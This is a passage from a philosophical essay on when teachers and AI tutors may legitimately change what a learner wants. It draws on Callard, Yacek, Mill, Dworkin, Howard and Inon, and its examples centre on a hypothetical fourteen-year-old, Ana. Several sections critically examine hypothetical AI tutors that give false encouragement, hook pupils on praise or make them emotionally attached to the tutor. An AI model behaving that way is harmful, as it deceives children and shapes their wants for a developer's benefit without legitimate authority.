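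*Revisiting The Transformative Classroom* (Yacek, 2022) lists four parts of aspiration: sensing that something is valuable, recognizing one's distance from it, acknowledging that one must become different to embrace it, and resolving to change. A teacher can provide occasions for the first two, and perhaps the third, but the resolution has to be the student's.

In *transform thyself*, an essay for general readers in Comment, Yacek describes a lesson by his high school physics teacher. None of the students knew Newton's second law, and the teacher said he wouldn't tell them. He sent them into the school's old, jerky elevator with a scale, a stopwatch and a calculator to watch how their weight changed when it started and stopped. They had twenty minutes to discover the law. Nobody did, as the teacher had expected. But Yacek recalls that they felt like explorers of the universe, and he thinks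 the aim was for them to be physicists for an hour.

Rousseau's tutor also withheld what he knew and let a boy struggle, but the tutor pretended to be lost, while the physics teacher was open about what he was doing. The physics teacher was less gentle, though. When students forgot something basic, he would mutter "stupid!" just loudly enough for them to hear. Yacek says they knew he wasn't really angry. But the method worked on Yacek, who remembers it fondly, and a classmate who dreaded the muttering might describe it differently.

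### Yacek's critics

Several reviewers doubt that schools can work like this. Bill Merrifield, who has taught in the Arab world, argues that Yacek takes Western ideals of individualism and self-discovery for granted. Yacek accepts that culture strongly shapes what students find valuable, and says he should have made this clear. But he denies the charge of individualism, because he had criticised the other models partly for cutting students off from their communities, and his own view of a good life is broadly Aristotelian. A farm child who falls in love with biology needn't leave for university, because she may come to see more in farm work. Yacek still wants students to have some room to reject what their communities hand them, so his reply reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it.

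Merrifield also worries that students would be exhausted if every teacher tried to win their devotion. Yacek replies that too few teachers do this for it to matter. That may be true of schools, but a developer who built one inspiring tutor could copy it into every subject on Ana's timetable.

Dahlbeck doubts that teachers can plan such changes at all. When he finished junior high school, his English teacher gave him a copy of the novel *Ragtime*. He didn't read it for a long time, and when he did, it made little impression. The gift itself changed him, though perhaps only when he looked back on it years later, and the teacher may have meant nothing by it. He adds that people never change in isolation, so it may be a mistake to look for one person's transformation. Yacek replies that not all transformations are accidents, and that teachers can learn only from the ones somebody intended.

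Fantuzzo admires Yacek's theory but thinks it treats a class as if it were one large student. He imagines two literature classes in which the teacher is trying to get students to value anti-racism, and only two students in each come to aspire to it. One class is lively and friendly, while in the other the rest sit in silence and probably resent the two. The first is plainly better, even though both have the same number of aspirants. Fantuzzo thinks this is because its students respect those who are trying to change, and so give them what he calls "aspirational standing." This seems to be a gap in Yacek's account, though once classmates admire aspiration, some students will fake it. The gap is even wider for a tutor that teaches Ana alone, since she doesn't see any classmates there who care about algebra.

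Mark Schroeder-Strong's psychologically minded review raises a different problem, that a student might aspire to humiliate his classmates and prove himself the cleverest of them. Yacek replies that this isn't aspiration, because aspiration is always towards something of real value. That rules out the bully, but it also means that to know whether a student is aspiring, we have to know both whether she is doing the work herself and whether what she is after is worth having.

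### What a person wants to want

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, propose a test that seems to avoid this by leaving the judgment to the person. The test uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one's own preferences are or will be. An influence passes if it changes what someone wants in a direction she would like. They add that people also have preferences about the method. Ana might be glad to like algebra and still object to being flattered into it.

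Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to recommender systems like the one that got Finley hooked on jazz. Other researchers had tried to penalise such systems for shifting users' tastes "unnaturally," counting as natural any shift that random recommendations would produce. Ashton and Franklin object that some people welcome having their tastes changed. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing a whole cuisine. A system that slowly gave him a taste for them would benefit him.

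The mushroom case is closer to self-cultivation than to aspiration, since the learner has a fair idea of what he is missing. Callard says a self-cultivator has a full preference for the preferences she is acquiring, whereas an aspirant doesn't know exactly what she will come to prefer or why it would be good. The meta-preference test therefore works best for people who can describe the want they would like to have. Jane could say only that she wants to appreciate music more, so a system would have to guess what would count as success.

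Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before changing anyone's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. They also admit a loophole: a system that must respect what people want to want could change that first, then get permission to change their other preferences.

A more recent proposal, by Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turns meta-preferences into limits on what an AI system may do to a person over time. One limit concerns inner coherence. It divides what someone wants into layers, from passing urges up through goals and commitments to values, and measures how far the layers disagree about what to do. In symbols, the sum of γᵗD(θₜ, sₜ) over all the time steps t must not exceed ε. D is the disagreement between the layers θ in situation s, γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict that the designers will tolerate. (Another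 limit asks whether the person would endorse the whole course of events at the end, which is a different justification.)

A coherence limit would catch a tutor that left Ana craving praise she was ashamed to crave. But Jane, who promises herself chocolate halfway through a symphony, is in conflict for months, so a strict limit would stop a tutor from helping her. This scheme also changes the meaning of "meta-preference", which for Franklin and colleagues is something the person has, because somebody else has to choose ε.

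### A pupil with no wish to change

Ana wants the answers and has no wish to want anything else, so the meta-preference test gives no clear result for her. If the lack of such a wish counts as a refusal, the tutor must not try to interest her in algebra at all, but if it counts as permission, the tutor may also use the praise and the cosy evening chats. The tutor could ask whether she would like to be someone who enjoys algebra, but she is fourteen and may just shrug, which would settle very little. Kanwal and Tran also cite research showing that people often form a preference while answering a question about it.

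Asking what Ana would want if she knew more doesn't help much either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that when someone's values really change, the new ones need not be better informed than the old. Suppose Ana says one Sunday that it might be nice to be a maths person. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference like this shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, such as her wish to go to bed on Monday night.

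Callard's view is more useful because it includes people who haven't started to aspire. In the stages that Fantuzzo draws from Yacek, some students are blocked by apathy, some only pretend to aspire, and some are "pre-aspirants," who are open to new values but haven't committed to any. Ana may be none of these. Perhaps she teaches herself to draw on weekends, and is already an aspirant in that rather than in algebra. Yacek thinks an educated person should value many things but pursue only a few with passion, so a tutor could reasonably teach Ana algebra without trying to make it one of her passions.

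If the tutor tries to interest Ana, it may provide the first glimpse, since she can't provide it herself. It might show her a problem with a surprising answer and let her wonder why. It may even use marks and praise to keep her going, as Jane uses chocolate. But Jane chose the chocolate to help her towards something she was already aiming for. As long as Ana has no such aim, the distant goal belongs to her teachers, and they are using the parental model even if they don't say so. Callard thinks pupils begin to outgrow that model in high school, so using it with Ana at fourteen is defensible but won't be for long.

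Ana first does some of the work of changing on the evening she covers the solution with her hand. A developer could look for such moments by offering her a way to get the reward without doing the algebra, which Jane would refuse and Brad would accept. If Ana were still picking easy exercises for the praise, she would take the offer every time.

The Ana who opens the tutor for its company is a harder case for this view. Making a friend is one of Callard's examples of aspiration, and this Ana may be working to get to know the tutor and learn to appreciate it. Nobody is forcing her, and she sees nothing wrong with it. To object, a defender of the view would have to say, as Yacek said of the bully, that she isn't aspiring, because there is no real friendship to be found. That may well be true, but it is a judgment about what is good for Ana, and it would apply no matter who changed what she wants.

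## The view that the learner's good and later approval justify the change

Adults often decide what is good for children, and few people object. A parent who takes a crying five-year-old to swimming lessons doesn't wait until the child sees a reason to like the water or starts trying to like it. On the paternalist view, a tutor may treat Ana the same way. She can't yet judge what is worth wanting, so someone who can may shape her wants for her own good, and she will approve when she is older.

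Paternalism here means acting on or for someone without her consent, for her own good. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines it more narrowly, as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's good. Most of his examples are laws, such as those requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. Ana's tutor interferes with her liberty a little if it locks the answers until she has tried the problem, and not at all if it praises her. But both measures have the same justification, that somebody else knows what would be good for her.

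### Mill's exception

Even John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, allows it for children. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." He limits this principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties" and says that children must be protected from their own actions as well as from other people.

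Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill against paternalism towards adults. The first is that adults usually know their own interests best and care about them most, so people who interfere tend to get it wrong. This argument is much weaker for children, who find it hard to put off a pleasure and often have a poor idea of what they will need later. The second is that making one's own choices is part of being a person, whether or not the choices are wise. This argument doesn't obviously stop applying to a fourteen-year-old. Noggle points out in *Special Agents* that we tell children when to bathe and sleep, and that this authority needs a justification if children are persons rather than pets or property.

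Mill's exception also has an ugly history. People who decide who is too immature to judge rarely include themselves, and Mill extended the exception to whole societies he considered backward. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them.

Mill had a further reason to distrust a beginner's wants. In a passage on government that Dworkin quotes, he writes, "The uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation," and adds that those who most need to become wiser usually want it least. His *Utilitarianism* proposes that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. A contented fool may disagree, but he has experienced only one of the two. Ana has copied many answers and has never worked out a hard problem, so by this test her maths teacher is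 a better judge than she is.

### A parent's wager

Dworkin accepts that parents may restrict a child's freedom, but only within a moral limit set by "future-oriented consent," the consent the child will come to give. He describes parental paternalism as a wager that she will eventually see that the restrictions were wise.

With adults, Dworkin looks for something closer to actual consent. Odysseus ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, so they did him no wrong by ignoring them. Most paternalistic laws lack such prior consent, so Dworkin suggests thinking of them as insurance policies that rational people would take out against their own weaknesses. These people would agree to protect goods such as health, which everyone needs whatever else they want. He notes that the same argument is used to defend compulsory education. It works well for teaching Ana enough arithmetic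 to understand a loan, but it is less convincing for giving her a love of algebra, which plenty of people live well without.

Dworkin also compares two mistaken people, one who is about to step out of a window because he thinks he will float, and another who knows the statistics on car crashes but thinks fastening a seat belt is too much bother. We would grab the first man without hesitation because he doesn't want to be hurt, but we are more reluctant to overrule the second because he disagrees with us about what matters. Dworkin still thinks the second man is irrational, and that after a bad crash he would admit the bother was trivial. Ana may be making either kind of mistake, or both. If she thinks that copying will get her through the exam, the tutor can correct her. But she may know that it won't and just care less about algebra than her teachers do.

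Because lawmakers are often ignorant or ill-intentioned, Dworkin would put a heavy burden of proof on them and require them to use the least restrictive method that works, even if it costs more. A developer who accepted the same rules would have to show that liking algebra does pupils some good, and that the tutor couldn't do them as much good just by explaining things.

*The Duty Against Paternalism* gives later consent an even larger role. It argues that even children can be free, and that we respect their freedom by intervening only with their consent, which may come afterward. On this view, Ana's approval at twenty would supply the permission for what the tutor did, as well as being a sign that the tutor had been right. It therefore matters that the tutor helped to form the person who gives that permission.

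### "She'll be glad we did it"

The philosopher Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, examines this reasoning in detail. Parents wonder whether to make their daughter Madison take classes for a college entrance test. They think she will complain now but be glad once she gets into a good college, and they conclude that it is all right to make her go. By "glad" Howard means that Madison prefers that things turned out this way, not that she is in a cheerful mood. The conclusion is only that the parents may treat Madison this way, so other people might still complain that she already had too many advantages.

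Applied to Ana, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the tutor gives Ana a liking for algebra, she will later be glad that it did.
2. If a person will later be glad of what someone did to her, she has no good complaint against it.
3. So Ana has no good complaint against the tutor.

The first premise is a prediction that might well be true, though Howard notes that whether someone is glad something was done can depend on who did it. Madison might not be glad if a friend's parents had forced her to take the classes.

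The second premise is the weak one. Howard's counterexample is the journalist A. J. Liebling's story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who went on television in Paris to explain why there were so few good young clowns. The clown said that when he was a child, his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, "bless him," but that nowadays some people would "take a poor view of that sort of thing." Howard imagines the father reasoning that he was glad his own father had done it, so his son would be glad too. The father would have predicted his son's approval correctly, but that would not have justified breaking the boy's legs.

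The problem with this approval is that the father's action also produced the man who gave it. Successful conditioning also produces people who approve of it. Abdullayeva mentions B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, in which the members of a community can choose whatever they like but have been brought up to want only what they can have. They would presumably be delighted with their upbringing. The Ana who now lives for easy praise may also be glad of her tutor, and the Ana who wants its company may be even more glad.

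Ana's approval supports the claim that the change was good only if approval is more likely after a good change than after a bad one. Suppose that nineteen out of twenty pupils approve after a tutor gets them interested in algebra, and that nineteen out of twenty also approve after a tutor gets them hooked on praise. Then Ana's approval should not change anyone's opinion of what her tutor did. If the second tutor changes pupils more thoroughly, so that more of them approve, Ana's approval could even count slightly against the claim.

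A person's later approval of a choice can be reasonable without justifying the choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a case where expecting to be glad is a good basis for deciding. She chooses to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she knows she'll be glad of it tomorrow, and that gladness would reflect a reason she already has, such as a deadline. But suppose a hearing mother is deciding whether her deaf baby should have cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the auditory nerve. If she decides against them, she will love the person he becomes and be glad of her choice. According to Howard, Harman thinks this gladness would be reasonable but that the mother should choose the implants anyway, because being deaf is worse than hearing. Howard and many deaf people doubt that it is worse. But Howard agrees that the mother's argument from later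 gladness is bad, because the mother could use the same argument to defend choosing the implants.

### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the standard discussion of wants that adjust to circumstances. Its title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has shifted, without the person noticing, to fit what she can get. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience that one option is better.

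One sign that a preference has adapted to a person's circumstances, rather than come from learning, is that it reverses when the circumstances do. A man might like the city until he has to move to the country, then prefer the country, and then prefer the city again as soon as he moves back. His preference follows where he lives and is weak evidence of which place suits him. If he had learned something from living in both, we would expect him to still prefer the country after moving back.

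Elster's fox fools itself, whereas Ana's tutor influences her from outside, and Elster treats manipulation by others separately. But his point about evidence still applies. If Ana would have come to like whatever the tutor rewarded, her liking for algebra shows only what the tutor rewarded, so it isn't evidence that the change was good for her. What she now wants may still be worth wanting. A dancer who takes up choreography after an injury and comes to love it may have adapted to the options that were left and still have found something excellent.

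### Approval that would be worth more

A defender of the argument could count Ana's approval only if she knows how the tutor changed her. Inon discusses a case from Plato's *Republic* in which Socrates suggests telling the citizens that they were all born from the earth, so that they will look after one another as siblings. Citizens who believed this might warmly approve of their education, but they would be approving of something that never happened. To give Ana the knowledge she needs, the tutor could show her the log of everything it had praised, with its reasons. The Ana who picks easy exercises might be mortified. Requiring this knowledge would expose changes that depend on concealment, but it wouldn't help with the case of the clown, who knew exactly what his father had done.

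Approval might also count for more if it lasts after the learner has tried alternatives. If Ana spends the summer drawing, never opens the tutor, and is still glad in September that she likes algebra, that is better evidence than her approval in June, because a taste that needed constant rewards would probably have faded. But thorough conditioning would also last through the summer, especially if it had taught her to look down on people who draw.

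We could also be wrong to dismiss an interest that fades over the summer. It might have been good for Ana but needed another year of help before it could survive on its own. *Utilitarianism* describes the capacity for nobler feelings as "a very tender plant" that can die simply because nothing feeds it.

Howard's repair is instead to consider how the child would feel in every relevant future, not just the one the parents have in mind. If the Fratellini father had left his son's legs alone, the grown son would surely have been horrified to hear of the plan. The deaf child, though, might grow up glad of either choice. So Howard condemns the father but thinks the mother may have been right to forgo the implants, even if she argued for it badly.

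For Ana, we would have to imagine at least a future Ana who likes algebra, one who needs praise and one who went on copying. The one who went on copying might wish that somebody had got her interested. It is harder to imagine the one who likes algebra wishing that nobody had. The one who needs praise may be content, but the other two would probably be relieved not to be her. This seems to be the best of the repairs that rely on the learner's own attitudes, since the person a change produces is no longer its only judge. But most of these women will never exist, so we are guessing what they would say. We would also have to decide how to weigh their views against each other and against those of Ana as she is now, which is a separate problem.

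The remaining way to fix the problem is to ask other people. Mill's competent judges are useful here because Ana's tutor did not shape their preferences. But they must know both lives, and it is easy to pick the wrong panel. Maths teachers, for example, are people who kept going with maths. Schools seldom ask someone who worked hard at maths for three years, enjoyed some of it and then gave it up for carpentry, though she also knows both lives.

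Mill had a similar difficulty with people who begin with enthusiasm for noble things and sink into idleness. He replied that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they gave them up, so their choice didn't count. The same reasoning would discount the choice of a mathematician who can no longer enjoy an idle evening. And even a fair panel could tell us only that solving problems is a better pleasure than copying answers, which Ana could accept and still prefer to spend her Saturdays drawing.

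These repairs can make Ana's approval decent evidence that the change was good for her, particularly if she approves after seeing the log and spending the summer away, and the carpenter agrees with her. But approval is only evidence, so the paternalist still has to say what is good for her and how far adults may go in pursuing it.

### An open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which limits what adults may do to them whether or not they later approve. Bertram Bandman, in *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), explains the idea through Feinberg's comparison with a trustee. Some rights that a child can't yet use are held in trust until she grows up, and adults can violate them in advance. Feinberg's example is that cutting off a child's legs violates her future right to walk.

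Feinberg also applied the right to schooling. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, when the children were about Ana's age. Feinberg thought an impartial decision would aim to send a child into adult life with "as many opportunities as possible." By that standard, a tutor that leaves Ana free to drop algebra for drawing does better than one that leaves her unable to work without applause.

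Taken literally, the standard is impossible to meet, because time spent on algebra can't be spent on the piano, and a child who kept every option open would never get good at anything. Joseph Millum's *Foundation of Child's Right to Open Future* rejects the demand for a maximally open future and finds a moderate version more plausible. His later article, *No right to an open future*, argues that there is no distinctive right to an open future, and that sound claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other rights that nobody disputes. This may well be right, and if so, Feinberg's idea no longer sets a separate limit on the paternalist. It still draws attention to the child's interest in being able to change her mind, which an enthusiastic teacher can easily forget.

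The political theorist Amy Gutmann, in *Democracy & Democratic Education*, gives another reason not to maximize openness. She argues that no education can maximize both individual freedom and civic virtue, and that reasonable people want some of each. We value free speech, for example, but also want other people not to spread harmful falsehoods. A school that teaches Ana to care whether a rumour is true before she passes it on makes her a little less free to become someone who happily spreads gossip. It does so largely for other people's sake, so its reason is only partly paternalistic. In her book *Democratic Education*, Gutmann divides authority over such matters among parents, the state and professional educators.

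Matthew Clayton would restrict adults much more. *What Parents May Teach their Children* (Franklin-Hall, 2019) sets out his argument. Clayton compares parents to a government because both coerce people who didn't choose to join, and both affect those people's whole lives. He concludes that parents shouldn't raise a child in a religion, or in any other contested ideal of how to live, that she might reasonably reject as an adult. Being able to leave later is not enough, because leaving may feel like a betrayal of her parents or of her own childhood.

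Clayton's test has an advantage over later approval. A thoroughly conditioned adult may never reject her upbringing, but we can still ask whether she could reasonably have rejected it. Franklin-Hall replies that parents can't avoid giving a child some first outlook, and that a supposedly neutral upbringing would mostly produce liberals. He therefore thinks parents may raise the child by their own values. Feinberg agreed, provided that the child also meets other outlooks at school. A tutor can teach Ana algebra without giving her such an outlook, but if it taught her to judge people's worth by their mathematical talent, it would be giving her an ideal that she could reasonably reject.

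The philosopher of education Colin Wringe asks whether education that transforms a learner's subjective self, rather than adding to what she knows, infringes her rights, however kind the teacher's motives. He concludes that it need not, because the learner remains free to criticize the teacher's values and needs some values to start from before she can make free moral choices. He adds that teachers can't predict how she will take what they say, since listeners often understand something different from what the speaker means.

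The point about starting values seems right, and it applies to tutors as much as to parents. Whether the other two points hold depends on the tutor. Ana is free to criticize the tutor's values only if it doesn't steer her away from doing so. A human teacher who misjudges a class may not find out for weeks, but an AI tutor can see how Ana responds to each message and adjust the next one. The better it gets at this, the less her unpredictability protects her.

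### Adult beginners

Suppose Ana's father, who is forty-five, uses the same tutor to learn music theory. He knows as little about it as she does about algebra. If being a poor judge of a subject were enough to justify paternalism, the tutor could shape his wants as freely as hers.

Mill would not have allowed it. He lets us reason with adults, persuade them and even plead with them, but not compel them. Elsewhere in *On Liberty*, he imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, we should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too absorbed to think. Ana's father is in no immediate danger, and there is plenty of time to tell him why he should practise his scales.

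He may be a novice in music, but he is competent to run his life, so he can decide how much music matters compared with his job and his sleep. He can also tell the tutor in advance to nag him whenever he skips a lesson. If Ana has drawn every weekend for years, she could be a better judge of drawings than her father, and a drawing tutor should take her opinions seriously. But that wouldn't make her ready to decide whether to leave school for art college.

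So childhood, in the sense that matters here, has more to do with a limited ability to weigh one thing against another over a whole life than with ignorance of a field. That ability grows slowly, and people don't all gain it at a fixed age. Some adults have less of it than some fourteen-year-olds, which is awkward for anyone who wants to protect children and leave adults alone. Dworkin warns against the tempting reply that we aren't really opposing imprudent adults' will because they would agree with us if they were fully rational.

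There are good reasons to use age anyway. Competence is hard to measure, and whoever measured it would often stand to gain from the result. Age also matters in itself, because someone has to give a child her first wants and she has built little on them yet. Ana's father has a marriage, a mortgage and a career that rest on what he already cares about, so a tutor that made him want to be a composer could do a lot of damage before he had a chance to be glad of the change.

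At fourteen, Ana is somewhere between a young child and an adult. Mill held that compelling people for their own good stops being acceptable once they can improve through "conviction or persuasion." Ana can already follow an argument that copying won't get her through the exam, even if she doesn't much like it. If the tutor can persuade her, her age doesn't justify changing what she wants without asking her.

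## The view that trust and rightful authority decide

On this view, some manipulation in teaching is acceptable, but only within the right kind of relationship, and only if whoever decided what the pupil should come to want had the standing to decide it. For example, Ana's maths teacher can tell her every week that she would love algebra if she gave it a chance, but Ana might move away from a stranger on a bus who said the same thing. A paternalist would ask whether algebra is good for Ana, and the stranger may well be right that it is, but the stranger has no such relationship with her and no standing to decide what she should want.

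Inon develops the part of this view that concerns relationships. He doesn't consider manipulation wrong in itself, so he proposes three tests for when a teacher may use it.

### Three tests

The first test is about consequences. A teacher should ask whether the method keeps working over the whole year, whether it works with other pupils, and what side effects it has. Inon complains that educational research rarely looks for side effects the way medical research does. If a technique raises the marks of 80 percent of a class, someone should find out what happened to the other 20 percent.

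The second test is how far the manipulation keeps either party from understanding the situation. Either may miss something they need to know. If a teacher orders a pupil to do ten extra problems, the pupil will probably ask why, and the teacher may learn something from the argument. If the teacher tricks her into doing them, there is no argument, and the pupil, in Inon's words, "is respected as a chooser but not as a knower."

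The third test is whether the manipulation breaks the trust between the people involved, which depends on what people in such a relationship expect of each other. Poker players expect bluffing but not marked cards. A patient whose doctor passes off a sugar pill as a drug may get better and still feel betrayed, because she trusted the doctor to use real medicine.

Inon would start with the relationship, because it determines what counts as a betrayal. A method that hardly works or does terrible damage can be ruled out early. If the pupil badly needs to know the truth, that need will probably outweigh everything else. Otherwise the teacher has to weigh the tests against each other in each case. Inon offers them as things to look out for rather than as a formula.

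He deliberately leaves out autonomy. He argues that philosophers define it in too many ways for a teacher to use, and that if it means governing oneself, manipulation often leaves it intact. He cites the philosopher Sarah Buss's point that few of us would want a courtship conducted entirely by rational argument, and he thinks few pupils would choose a dry lesson over a captivating one. That is true of lessons, but it seems hasty to extend the point to changes in what someone wants, which may last for years. The tests can count a closed mind as a bad consequence only if someone thinks to check for it.

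### False encouragement

The tests give a fairly clear result for a teacher who says "I am sure you can do this" without being sure. The idea that high expectations help goes back to a 1966 study by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson. They gave children an intelligence test and told the teachers that it had identified some who were about to make unusual gains, though they had picked those children at random. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained more than the others, mostly in the first and second grades. This became famous as the Pygmalion effect, and some writers concluded that teachers should act as if they expected great things of every pupil.

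Inon points out that the experiment didn't test this advice, because the teachers believed what they had heard and only the researchers knowingly deceived anyone. A teacher who follows the advice has to pretend, and the psychologist Bella DePaulo concluded that people who pretend to have high expectations are slightly less convincing than people who have them. The effect is also smaller than its fame suggests. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research and found that teachers' expectations are sometimes self-fulfilling, but that the effects are typically small and probably fade. They may be powerful for pupils from stigmatized groups.

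An AI tutor might deceive better than a teacher, because typed text doesn't show nervousness, but it can't hide the learner's results. Ana's tutor estimates that she has a one in five chance of solving a problem. If it tells her before each of ten such problems that it is sure she will solve it, she will fail about eight of them. She may decide that the tutor's opinion is worthless and stop believing it even when it is right. Worse, she may keep believing it and conclude that the failures are her fault.

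The tutor also learns less by lying. If it had told Ana her real chance and asked what was making these problems hard, she might have said that she had never understood negative numbers.

Inon's view of trust is that teachers owe their pupils truthfulness, goodwill and competence. At a minimum, a teacher mustn't harm pupils, let them come to harm, or deceive them without good cause. These duties can conflict, and a competent teacher knows how to balance them. A teacher who has just met a discouraged boy may have good cause to be encouraging rather than frank, because he would take frankness as a sign that she didn't care about him. If he has known her for a year and is sure of her goodwill, she can tell him the truth. Inon also excuses the deception when a teacher sends a restless child to water plastic plants.

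So he accepts some false encouragement but rejects it as a policy, which counts heavily against Ana's tutor. A teacher can decide to lie to one child once, but a tutor that produces the line whenever a pupil's estimate is low is following a policy from its first day. A language model could perhaps judge each case separately, but then somebody would have adopted the more alarming policy of letting software lie to children whenever it calculated that lying was best.

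### A quiz and its owner

Inon's other classroom case is Kahoot!, a quiz platform that reported over a billion players a year when he wrote. Questions appear on a big screen, pupils answer on their own devices, and faster correct answers score more points. After each question, the screen shows who is winning.

Kahoot! does well on part of the first test. Most pupils enjoy it, Inon's pupils kept asking to play, and one study found much the same effect after five months of use in every lecture as after a single use. It is less clear how much pupils learn, because most studies asked them what they thought they had learned, but there is some evidence that it helps with vocabulary. Some pupils, though, came to want to win, and Inon has seen them log in on several devices or wait to see what others answered.

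His objection about understanding is that the rules reward speed and give pupils no way to answer "I don't know." Pupils who play often may come to believe that clever people are quick and that guessing is better than admitting ignorance. This objection fits the standard quiz better than the whole product. Muchuweni (2026) describes slower modes that give pupils time to reflect, and Kahoot! advises teachers that the value of a session lies in the feedback, not the final ranking. But teachers have to choose a slower mode and pass on the advice, whereas the standard quiz shows the ranking automatically.

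Inon is more troubled by the company's interests. In 2020 Kahoot! was worth about 1.4 billion dollars. It gives teachers a basic version for free and sells professional ones, so pupils who enjoyed it at school may later buy it at work, after their teachers advertised it without pay. One of its founders said in 2016 that the company was interested in how people were playing, not in what they were teaching. Inon compares a teacher who uses it to one who hands out free sweets from the manufacturer. He thinks this might breach the pupils' trust, and recommends telling them how the company makes money and what assumptions are built into the game. He has no such worry about a game that a teacher invents, such as one in which pupils write a story for a minute and then pass it on, because she can change the rules to suit the class and no company profits from it.

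The profit motive is hardly hidden, and Inon himself calls it "almost obvious." Textbook publishers also make money from schools, but they get paid whether or not pupils long for the textbook. A company whose income depends on engagement earns more if pupils long for its product, and it also designs that product. The conflict would be sharper in a tutor that talks to Ana, because the tutor could make her want it in ways that a quiz can't, for instance by telling her that it missed her.

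### Trusted and trustworthy

The third test seems flawed, because a skilled manipulator can earn trust and often begins by doing so. If Ana trusts her tutor completely, nothing it does will feel to her like a betrayal, so the tutors that manipulate best would pass most easily.

The reply is that the test concerns whether someone deserves trust, regardless of whether they have it. Inon gives little weight to research on the qualities people in schools look for in those they trust, because it shows only what makes someone seem trustworthy. A teacher who fakes concern may be very popular, but her pupils trust her for a bad reason. Being trusted also doesn't permit someone to do anything they like. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan imagines Odysseus's men tying him to the mast, as he asked, and then taking the opportunity to mutiny.

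Software perhaps can't be trustworthy in the way a teacher can. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship*, an essay for university teachers, argues that good teachers hold themselves to standards and get pupils to do the same. Their confidence moves a pupil because it comes from a person. The essay says that an AI tutor can't make commitments, and that pupils know nobody is there to be proud of them. The claim about what pupils know is doubtful, since the Ana who opens her laptop at night to be with the tutor either doesn't know this or doesn't mind. But if the essay is right about everything else, she is trusting something that can't make commitments to her.

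A defender of the view doesn't have to settle what a tutor is capable of. A tester can check its truthfulness by comparing what it tells pupils with its own estimates, and its competence by seeing what they learn. To judge goodwill, we can look at who built and chose the tutor, and what they gain if Ana grows attached to it. Ana can't check these things, but pupils have never vetted their own teachers either. Parents, schools and the state do it for them when they entrust children to a teacher, so the view depends on who has the authority to make that decision.

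### Who may decide what Ana should want

Doctors and patients mostly agree that the aim of medicine is health, but Inon notes that educators have no such agreement about the aim of education. Some put citizenship first, while others put critical thinking, well-being or national identity first, and in a democracy this disagreement is likely to continue. Since many reasonable people may reject a teacher's aim, the teacher can't justify manipulating a pupil just by naming a good one, and someone must also have the right to choose it.

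Ana's parents have a strong claim because they know her best and are responsible for her. But some parents want very little for their child or care far too much about one goal. Her teachers know what there is to enjoy in algebra and what pupils her age can manage, though their authority is delegated by the parents and the public. The state requires her to attend school, and her parents may not share its interest in what future citizens care about. Gutmann proposes dividing authority among all three, which has the advantage of letting each object to the others.

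Ana has a claim too, because she will have to live with whatever she comes to want. She could hardly have exercised that claim at six, but at fourteen she can say that she would rather get good at drawing, and the adults should need a reason to overrule her.

The firm that makes the tutor has no authority of its own to change what children want. AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and those rules don't give them authority over other people's children. A school that hires a swimming coach lends him its authority to teach children to swim, and even to get them to enjoy swimming, but not to make them want his brand of goggles. A school that adopts an algebra tutor can likewise let it try to interest pupils in algebra without letting it make them fond of the tutor itself.

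In practice, the terms of the loan are vague. A contract may require the tutor to cover linear equations but not specify how warm it should be, how often it should praise pupils, or whether it should suggest one more problem at ten at night. Somebody at the firm decides these things, and those decisions may do more than the syllabus to change what Ana wants. Pietarinen et al. say we lack criteria for telling legitimate uses of AI in teaching from manipulative ones, and they hope to produce, among other things, a "legitimacy audit." An audit could at least show such decisions to people who have the standing to make them.

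The number of pupils also matters. If a certain way of praising people leaves one pupil in a hundred caring more about praise than about the subject, a teacher with a hundred pupils a year does this to one of them, while an AI tutor with five million does it to fifty thousand and moves them all in the same direction. Human teachers' bad habits vary, so a girl who has learned to work for one teacher's gold stars may have a teacher next year who gives out fewer. Inon makes a similar point about Kahoot!. People use it in many subjects, from childhood through to training at work, so its assumptions about cleverness may affect them more deeply than those of a weekly pub quiz.

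A change on that scale also concerns people other than the tutor and the pupil. If a firm made half a country's teenagers a little keener on computing and a little less keen on history, it would help decide what sort of country they will run, and voters would have no say. This could be wrong even if all the teenagers were better off.

On the other hand, one AI tutor is easier to supervise than a hundred thousand teachers. Officials could read its instructions, test it on simulated pupils and demand a correction that reaches every classroom on the same day.

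### What public authorities have done

So far, public authorities have mostly used their power to forbid things. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains three bans that matter for AI tutors. The bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, a company that breaks them can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

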